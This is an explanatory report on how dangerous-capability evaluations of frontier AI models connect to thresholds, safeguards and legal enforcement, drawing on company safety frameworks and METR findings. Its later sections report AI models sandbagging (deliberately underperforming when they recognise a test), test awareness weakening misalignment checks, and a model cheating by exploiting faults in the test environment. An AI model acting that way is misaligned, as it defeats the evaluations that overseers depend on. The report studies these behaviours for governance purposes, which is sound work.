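# Linking Detection of Dangerous AI Capabilities to Enforceable Mitigation

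## The loop from a test result to an enforced safeguard

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks unaided. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States run similar tests. These tests reduce risk only if someone is required to respond when a model shows a dangerous ability, the response works, and someone with authority can step in when the developer does too little.

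In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same report says that most AI risk management is still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. Whether a worrying test result leads to safeguards therefore still depends largely on the company's willingness to act.

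### Terms, with one example

One dangerous capability would be coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the ideas behind the first company policies, works through a version of this case in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the barrier of expertise for anyone with access to it. Experts dispute how far advice alone would get a novice, and controls on materials might still stop one. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that no existing model came close to this capability, but the 2025 releases show that some developers could no longer be sure.

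The ability to coach the novice is a *dangerous capability*, meaning something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems. As a rule of thumb, it suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. The rule applies whatever the developer intended, since models can pick up such skills in training without anyone seeking them.

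A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. The ideal test here would compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, over the whole task. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so testers use stand-ins such as laboratory work on harmless organisms or hard biology questions. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the model's full ability during a test, through better prompts, further training or extra tools. It matters because a model that fails when testers make little effort may succeed for a more patient user.

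A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, described in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards. Some developers also set a lower *alert threshold* to give themselves time to prepare the safeguards. A developer publishes its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a *safety framework*, which *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) classes as a kind of risk management policy. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

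A *declaration* is the formal decision that a model has crossed a threshold, or that the developer must treat it as if it had. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. The definition therefore includes the second case, and any decision that relies on a capability being absent needs a wide safety margin.

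*Mitigation* is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, including usage filters, security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and a halt in training. A *safeguard* is a particular mitigation applied to a model or to access to it. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. *Enforcement* is the use of legal power to obtain evidence, order a measure or impose a penalty.

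### The five links

Between the test and the penalty lie five steps, each of which takes something from the step before.

| Link | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A model and a set of evaluations | The developer's testers, sometimes with outside evaluators or a government institute | Results, with a record of how hard the testers tried |
| Declare | The results and the threshold | Usually the developer's leadership | A formal decision on whether the threshold's requirements apply |
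| Mitigate | The declaration and the safeguards it calls for | The developer's engineers and security staff | Working safeguards, or a delayed or halted model |
| Verify | The safeguards and data on how they perform | Teams that attack the safeguards; auditors | A finding on residual risk |
| Enforce | Evidence that an earlier link has failed | A regulator or court | An order or a penalty, and a return to testing |

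Suppose testers find that the model gives novices real help with the weapon. Someone still has to decide, and put on record, that the model has crossed the threshold. That person usually works for the company that hopes to sell the model.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out two jobs for mitigation in this example. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was called ARC Evals at the time.) The developer has to stop users from getting the help, and it has to stop thieves from getting the weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. If it can't stop users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't keep the weights from thieves, it should secure them as well as it can and develop no more models of that kind until its security improves.

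A red team (people whose task is to defeat a safeguard) verifies the first job by trying to extract the forbidden help. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's version, the team certifies the safeguard only if its attempts fail. Weight security is harder to certify because it consists of many separate practices, and one weak practice can undo the rest.

Enforcement matters when an earlier step has failed, such as when testers skipped a difficult evaluation, executives withheld the result, or a filter doesn't work. An enforcement order requires the developer to fix the fault and test again. This makes the process a *closed loop*, in which a finding requires a response, someone checks the response, and the check can lead to further action. Shevlane and colleagues outlined much of this in 2023, including evaluation that continues after release, because users find new applications and developers keep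 changing their models. But they left open whether developers would have to act on the results. They wrote that risk assessments would "inform (or bind)" the developer's decisions, and a developer could disregard an assessment that only informs.

### What makes a requirement enforceable

A requirement binds an unwilling developer when someone has stated the duty in advance, an outside body is entitled to the evidence, that body or another has the power to order action, and refusing carries a penalty.

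Each condition makes up for a weakness in the others. If nobody stated the duty beforehand, the developer can argue afterwards about where the line was. If the outside body has no right to the evidence, it learns only what the company chooses to tell it. If it has the evidence but no power to give orders, it cannot stop the coaching model from going on sale, and if its orders carry no penalty, the developer can ignore them. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked governments for something close to the full set: mandatory risk assessments with the burden of proof on the developer, deep access for outside auditors from the start of development, authority to halt development and deployment, and legal liability for harms that a developer could have foreseen and prevented.

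A voluntary pledge can meet the first condition and none of the rest. The clearest case is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted that May. Signatories promised to define the thresholds at which risk becomes intolerable, to go ahead only if residual risk would stay below them, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach if it publicly explains why. The duty to provide evidence is much weaker than these promises. Companies report publicly on what they have done unless that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and they share more with their home governments "as appropriate". Each company decides for itself how these qualifications apply. The text gives nobody the power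 to issue orders and contains no penalty.

One of the promises was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025, so by that count at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none. The commitments set no consequence for failing to publish one.

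A serious argument for leaving a pledge some flexibility is that if careful developers stop at a threshold and careless ones continue, the careless ones end up with the most capable models and the world may be no safer. METR therefore suggested in 2023 that a company might reserve the right to continue when rivals' work poses unacceptable risks and the company has exhausted other remedies, provided it tells its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe. But the company that benefits from the exception also decides when it applies. A law that binds every developer in a market removes much of the excuse for continuing, though only within that market, and Karnofsky concedes that complete worldwide enforcement looks extremely hard.

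### How small weaknesses multiply

Suppose that each of the five links holds 90% of the time and that the links fail independently of one another. The chance that all five hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. Roughly two dangerous findings in five would go astray somewhere between the test and the remedy. Making one link perfect raises the total only to about 66%. For the whole loop to hold 90% of the time, every link would have to hold about 98% of the time.

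These numbers are illustrative, and real failures are correlated. A company rushing to release may test less thoroughly, delay the declaration and accept a weak check on its filters. If each link still holds 90% of the time, the whole loop could hold as little as 50% of the time, if no two links ever fail in the same case, or as much as 90%, if they always fail together. When failures cluster, as in the rushed company, the total rises above 59%, but verification and enforcement are also most likely to be missing in the cases where earlier links have broken.

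The calculation also assumes that enforcement is always necessary. A developer that is willing to act doesn't need an order, so the calculation fits the cases enforcement is meant for, in which the developer would prefer to do nothing.

### Where the idea came from

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper arguing for dangerous-capability evaluations. They asked developers to write internal policies for responding to the results, and asked policymakers to mandate outside audits and build the evaluations into regulation.

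The first such policy came four months later, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. As Anthropic explained in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models. It credited ARC Evals, now METR, with originating the approach. A week later, ARC Evals published its own account, which had five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first four closely match the links above. The fifth, accountability, meant that outsiders could see whether a company was keeping its word and criticise it if not. ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it reworded that passage in October 2023 after readers worried that it was offering company policies as a substitute for regulation.

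The phrase "if-then commitments" dates from the same month. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the first version of their *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) urged companies to name the specific measures they would take if their models showed specific red-line capabilities. They meant this as a stopgap until regulation was complete.

Karnofsky took the term from them and generalized it: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects the weapon-coaching model next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both sign. The second person expects to spend little beyond the cost of testing. In 2024, Karnofsky also thought it was too early to write particular commitments into law, because the science of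 evaluation was so young. He expected companies to experiment first, with standards and audits to follow, and regulation perhaps two years or so away. He did not claim that the form suits every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting.

The Seoul commitments spread the practice beyond the first few companies, and at the same summit 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. All twelve company policies in METR's December 2025 survey describe safeguards on deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of weights. Nine set capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, eight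 give conditions for halting development, and nine include a schedule for testing. The least common element, found in seven policies, is a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities during tests. Omitting it is a serious weakness because every later step depends on the test result.

A tally like this records which elements are present but gives little information about how strong they are. Under accountability, METR counts intentions to set up internal or external oversight. None of its nine elements is a power for an outsider to compel the company, which a company's own policy could hardly create. The tally also goes out of date quickly. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

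By the time of the survey, some of these promises had legal counterparts. METR compares the company policies with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and with California's Senate Bill 53. The California law, which came in less than Karnofsky's two years, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

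## Setting the threshold that triggers action

When a law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the wording of the framework's thresholds determines when the developer has to act. Whoever writes a threshold must choose what to measure and what level triggers action, and must leave engineers enough time to build the safeguards before a model reaches that level.

### Compute, capability and risk

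A *training compute threshold* is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. A US executive order, since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *capability threshold* is based on what the model can do. A *risk threshold* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as in a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a thousand people.

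If a model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, a compute threshold would catch it because of the amount of computation used to train it, before anyone had tested it on biology. A capability threshold would catch it once testers found that it could do this. A risk threshold would catch it only after someone had estimated how many people would try to make a weapon, how often controls on materials would stop them and how well the model's filters work, and had found the remaining chance of an attack too high.

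| Trigger | Ease of checking | Closeness to harm | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easiest: a single number that outsiders can verify | Distant: a rough proxy for ability and a rougher one for danger | Easy: better methods reach the same ability with less compute |
| Capability | Harder: depends on good tests and serious elicitation | Closer: shows what a user could do, but not whether anyone would | Moderate: weak testing or a narrow reading of the wording keeps a model below the line |
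| Estimated risk | Hardest: nobody has a reliable method of estimation | Closest: measures the harm itself | Easy: the developer can choose assumptions that give a low figure |

Experts broadly share these judgements. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 people from government, business, academia and civil society scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in September and October 2024. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers outside it.

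Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (an average of 1.20), and they agreed less strongly with using compute to choose which systems need a closer look (0.68). They wanted capability thresholds to show when a model needs more safeguards (1.21), but they agreed just as strongly that the limits of current evaluations make such thresholds hard to set and check. They also wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about release (1.22). When asked whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, their answers averaged exactly zero. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor state of risk estimation.

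It makes sense to use all three for different purposes. Compute can select the models that need testing, a capability finding can trigger the safeguards, and a risk estimate can justify where the capability threshold is set. Companies may resist parts of this. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79).

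### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyberattack capability. A model is *High* if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model or uses it widely inside the company.

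A model equipped with tools reaches *Critical* if it can develop, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches *Critical* if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A great deal of money can therefore depend on how a few adjectives, such as "hardened", are interpreted.

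The phrase "all severity levels" is ambiguous. On a strict reading, it requires exploits for minor, moderate and severe flaws, so a model that found only the most damaging ones would not meet the threshold. It could also mean that the model can develop exploits for even the most severe flaws. This looser reading makes more sense as a measure of danger, but a company that wanted to continue training could defend the strict one. The framework also gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", and a lawyer could argue about whether a person who picks the target and sets up the tools has intervened.

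OpenAI had to apply these words to its Astra model. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared that the model met the Critical level and explained the level in plainer language, which leaves out severity and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". As evidence, OpenAI cited a perfect score on a public benchmark, results on 20 recent high-severity flaws, and expert-led tests in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On a strict reading, this would be thin evidence for "many" systems and "all" severities. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company in a greater hurry could have used the same text to conclude that the model did not meet the Critical level.

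The thresholds for biological weapons differ in other ways. The table below compares OpenAI's High level with two thresholds that METR quotes in its December 2025 survey. Anthropic's wording comes from version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help achieves | Compared with what |
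|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them | The definition names no baseline |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

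A model that helped a graduate make a weapon but not use it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Google DeepMind sorts attackers by resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic sort them by skill. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels and defines them as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. But the level that applies here depends on expected harm, so testers cannot apply it without the kind of estimate that a risk threshold needs.

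The companies' upper levels also differ. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can produce one without human help. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covers a model that can help moderately resourced state programmes.

If a company uses today's tools as the baseline for judging its model, every capable model that a rival releases makes the company's next one look less dangerous. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several other companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could slip collectively as a result.

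The SaferAI study scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their *risk tolerance*, meaning the most risk they will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, though OpenAI does define severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is in the right place or whether a revision has moved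 it. The study also found that major steps, including pausing development, were qualified by phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

These scores hold AI companies to a harsh standard, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their practices. They also rate what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the field's youth explains only part of the gap.

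### Tripwires with a test attached

One remedy for vague wording is to write each threshold together with a test that would show whether it has been crossed. Karnofsky (2024) proposed this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, after noting that companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He calls a capability that triggers strong safeguards a *tripwire* and gives five criteria for a good one.

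- It connects to a plausible account of how society would come to harm.
- The necessary mitigations are hard to build. If they are cheap, companies should simply adopt them now.
- The potential damage is very high, with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
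- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

The damage has to remain high after society has reacted. Large-scale fraud might not meet this condition, because banks would probably tighten their defences after the first incidents.

Karnofsky ends up with six candidates. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, one through advice to non-experts and the other through help to moderately resourced states. Two involve cyberattacks, one through help to state programmes and the other through faster discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws. The last two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating or accelerating AI research.

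He pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapon-coaching model, testers would ask it to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be unable to help with the real thing, but nobody would have a practical way to show that, so the developer should arguably act as if it could. Testers can then design tests that are easier to run, based on abilities the limit eval requires. A model that fails those would probably fail the limit eval too.

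A limit eval for OpenAI's Critical level might specify how many systems the model must breach, how well defended they must be and how much help the testers may give. Most arguments over what "many" and "hardened" mean would then happen before anyone had a model to protect. Limit evals are expensive, though, and still require some judgement. Four of Karnofsky's own six tripwires, for example, contain the word "dramatically". He presents them as a sketch, and none had an in-depth public analysis of the threat behind it when he wrote.

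### How much warning an alert threshold needs

Even a precise capability threshold is of little use if safeguards take six months to build and nobody starts building them until a model crosses it. A short calculation shows how far below that threshold the alert must be set.

Call the capability threshold X and the alert threshold A. Suppose that the capability measure doubles every *d* months, that tests are *T* months apart and that safeguards take *L* months to build. In the worst case, a model scores just below A. Nobody reacts until the next test, *T* months later, and the safeguards take another *L* months. By then the measure has grown to A × 2^((T+L)/d). For the safeguards to be ready in time, that figure must not exceed X, so

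A ≤ X / 2^((T+L)/d).

If tests run every three months, the mitigation takes six months to build and the doubling time is four months, the threshold must be divided by 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, so the alert must be set at about 21% of the threshold. With a doubling time of seven months, it can be set at about 41%.

Saving a month on testing raises the alert level as much as saving a month on building safeguards. At the four-month doubling time, monthly tests alone would raise the alert to about 30% of the threshold, and building safeguards in three months instead of six would alone raise it to about 35%. If the company has already built the safeguards, it can set the alert at 59% of the threshold.

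Overestimating the doubling time can leave engineers too little time to do their work. Suppose a company expects a doubling time of seven months and sets its alert at 41% of the threshold. If the true doubling time is four months, it will go from the alert level to the threshold in just over five months. If the next test takes up three of those months, the engineers will have about two months for six months' work.

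The formula assumes smooth growth on a scale where twice the score means twice the relevant ability. It also assumes that the company tests every model it is developing and that the results are accurate, though they often aren't. A sudden jump, perhaps from a new training method, can take a model past both thresholds between tests.

Something close to this happened in 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to recover a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That rate of growth amounts to doubling about every two months. Suppose a company had set its capability threshold at 70% on this exercise and expected a seven-month doubling time. The alert would have sat at about 29%, GPT-5 would have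 passed just beneath it, and the November model would have cleared both lines at once. (A percentage score is a poor fit for the formula in any case, since 76% has no room to double.)

OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High, which in effect sets the alert at zero. Some of the resulting work on safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary. High also serves as an early warning of Critical. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by 7 August it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, so six months had not been enough to get every activity ready.

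Another approach is to choose triggers that need no forecast. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, suggested basing them on measures of how people use a model or on incident reports. Painter, METR's policy director, expected it to become harder to show that a model lacks a capability, because models were catching up with even the hardest tests. Incident reports, however, can trigger action only after something has gone wrong.

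OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a trigger based on the stage of development. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to release. A model therefore can't avoid review because of a weak test or a dispute over the wording of a threshold. What counts as passing the review is still open to dispute, and the company decides that too.

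### Who should draw the line

The first argument for having government set the threshold is that companies have a conflict of interest. A company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it when a model gets close. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, eleven days after saying that it could not rule out Critical capability. Its stated aim was to bring stronger safeguards into training, and the revision may well be stricter. But nothing in a voluntary framework would stop another company from loosening its own, and Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened over time with no clear justification.

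Experts in the 2024 survey strongly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process received their second-highest level of agreement (1.54). They also leaned against thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42), preferring panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey never asked whether thresholds are the right tool, so it may have nudged respondents towards them.

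The usual objection to government thresholds is that they go out of date before anyone can amend them. This objection is strong for numerical thresholds. More efficient training makes a compute limit less effective, and benchmarks quickly become less useful. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark, which therefore can't measure further improvement, and OpenAI built a newer version because it worried that the original problems had leaked into training data.

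Descriptions of harm last much longer than tests. The version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky quoted in 2024 covered a model that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a weapon, and the 2025 version keeps the core of that description. A legislature could therefore put the harmful outcome and the duty to respond into law, and let a technical body update the tests. Survey respondents wanted thresholds to be both enforceable (1.46) and "future-proof" (1.47), which the survey team took to mean frequently updated. This split could achieve both if the technical body has the staff and access to keep the tests current.

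The code of practice under Europe's AI Act, as METR quotes it, asks companies for measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, but companies still write the tiers themselves. Even so, outside requirements may lead companies to cover more risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the European code and California's law, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is among the three categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks.

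In late 2026 OpenAI called for all developers to share the same thresholds, so that the more careful ones don't fall behind. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Perplexity has much the same weakness as compute, since it tracks general ability and doesn't identify specific dangers.

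It is also harder for outsiders to check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. In the 2024 survey, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold received the most agreement of the 98 statements.

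## Turning test results into evidence that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold works only if someone can show whether a model has crossed it. A capability evaluation gives only a *lower bound* on what a model can do, because tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out.

A model's real ability may be far higher than a test shows. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A company with a threshold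 at 50% would have concluded from the first result that the model was below the threshold, and from the later results that it was above.

### What a reassuring result assumes

A model *passes* a dangerous-capability test when testers don't find the capability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that must hold for a pass to be good evidence of safety. Three of them concern the model being tested.

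The testers must have considered every relevant way of causing harm. A company that tests only whether a model can coach novices learns little about whether the model could help a trained virologist. For misuse, testers have to think of everything an attacker would think of, which is hard when the attacker is a state. For harm by a model acting on its own, they also have to anticipate methods that no person has considered.

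The tasks in the test must also be good stand-ins for the harmful tasks. A model's failure on a stand-in is reassuring only if the model would also fail the harmful task, which may not be true if there is an unexpected shortcut. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several ways of choosing stand-ins in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Testers can pick a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies it. They can also have novices work through a harmless simulation of most of the process, which costs more but relies less on experts having picked the right bottleneck. The cheapest method is to compare the model with an earlier one that the developer judged safe, but any mistake about the earlier model then carries over to the new assessment.

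Finally, testers must elicit enough of the model's abilities. For misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. They can gain an advantage by training the model further on the dangerous task and by using a version without safety training, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. They lose most of this advantage if someone steals the weights. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that testers have done so.

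A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Further training can counter this when people can supply examples of the right answer, but they can't do so for attacks that nobody has invented. Awareness of being tested can distort other assessments too. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such awareness might have weakened the company's checks for misaligned behaviour, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour was very low.

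An alert threshold relies on assumptions about models that don't exist yet. *Declare and Justify* lists seven of these assumptions. Some of them apply the first three to *precursors*, the lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one.

| Assumption about future models | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every threat the next model could pose | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for models acting on their own |
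| The tests measure the precursors well | Perhaps for misuse; no clear way for models acting on their own |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers have fully elicited the precursors | Perhaps for misuse; no clear way for models acting on their own |
| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch | No, because nobody can predict its size |
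| Testers are tracking everything that improves models | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Not without a track record, which nobody has |

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. By their own account, many of the assumptions can't be justified today, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly might have to stop most frontier development. A less drastic part of their argument, which is easier to adopt, is that a developer that can't justify its assumptions should still run the tests but shouldn't use a pass to argue that the model is safe.

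### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Of the 760 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, or about 5%. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models because of poor elicitation, 820 models pass and 100 of them are dangerous, or about 12%.

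Whether 5% is low enough depends on how large the harm is compared with the burden of the safeguard. If a safeguard imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents a harm of 50 units, it is worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 1/50, or 2%. The expected harm without the safeguard is about 2.6 units after a pass on the better test and about 6 after a pass on the worse one, so the developer should add the safeguard in both cases. A pass would justify leaving it out only if the test caught about 93% of dangerous models, or if the chance of danger had been below about 8% before the test.

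This is why it can make sense for developers to add safeguards when they "cannot rule out" a capability, as several did in 2025 and as OpenAI did with Astra. The chance that the model has the capability only has to be large enough, given the potential harm, to justify the burden of the safeguards, so developers don't have to believe that the model is dangerous.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the 80% would be especially hard to measure, because testers would need models already known to be dangerous. The example also treats danger as all or nothing and assumes the safeguard works perfectly. If the safeguard prevented only half the harm, the break-even point would rise to 4%.

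Another test helps only if its errors differ from the first test's. If the errors are independent, a model that passes both tests has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if both tests use the same weak scaffolding and miss the same dangerous models, the chance stays at 5%.

The calculation also treats all the costs and harms as if one party bore them. In practice, the developer spends engineering time on the safeguard and loses sales, legitimate users such as biologists put up with refusals, and the public bears most of the harm from an attack. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would break even at 20%. At 12%, it would release the model without the safeguard, which would be the right decision if it counted only its own costs and harms.

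### A measurement that depended on how testers scored cheating

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. Testers give a model software tasks and record how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For one earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The range is wide, but narrow enough to show that the model was in line with the existing trend.

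In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
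| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems natural because the model hasn't done the task, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids deciding whether the model could have done the task, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

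METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well have been right, but it was not based on the test designed to inform it, and part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

Longer tasks may help, and METR added some in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model can therefore look close to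 a threshold for automated research when tested on tasks that a computer can mark, but far from it when tested on choosing what to research.

Stand-in tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do under test conditions, which may be easier than real-world conditions.

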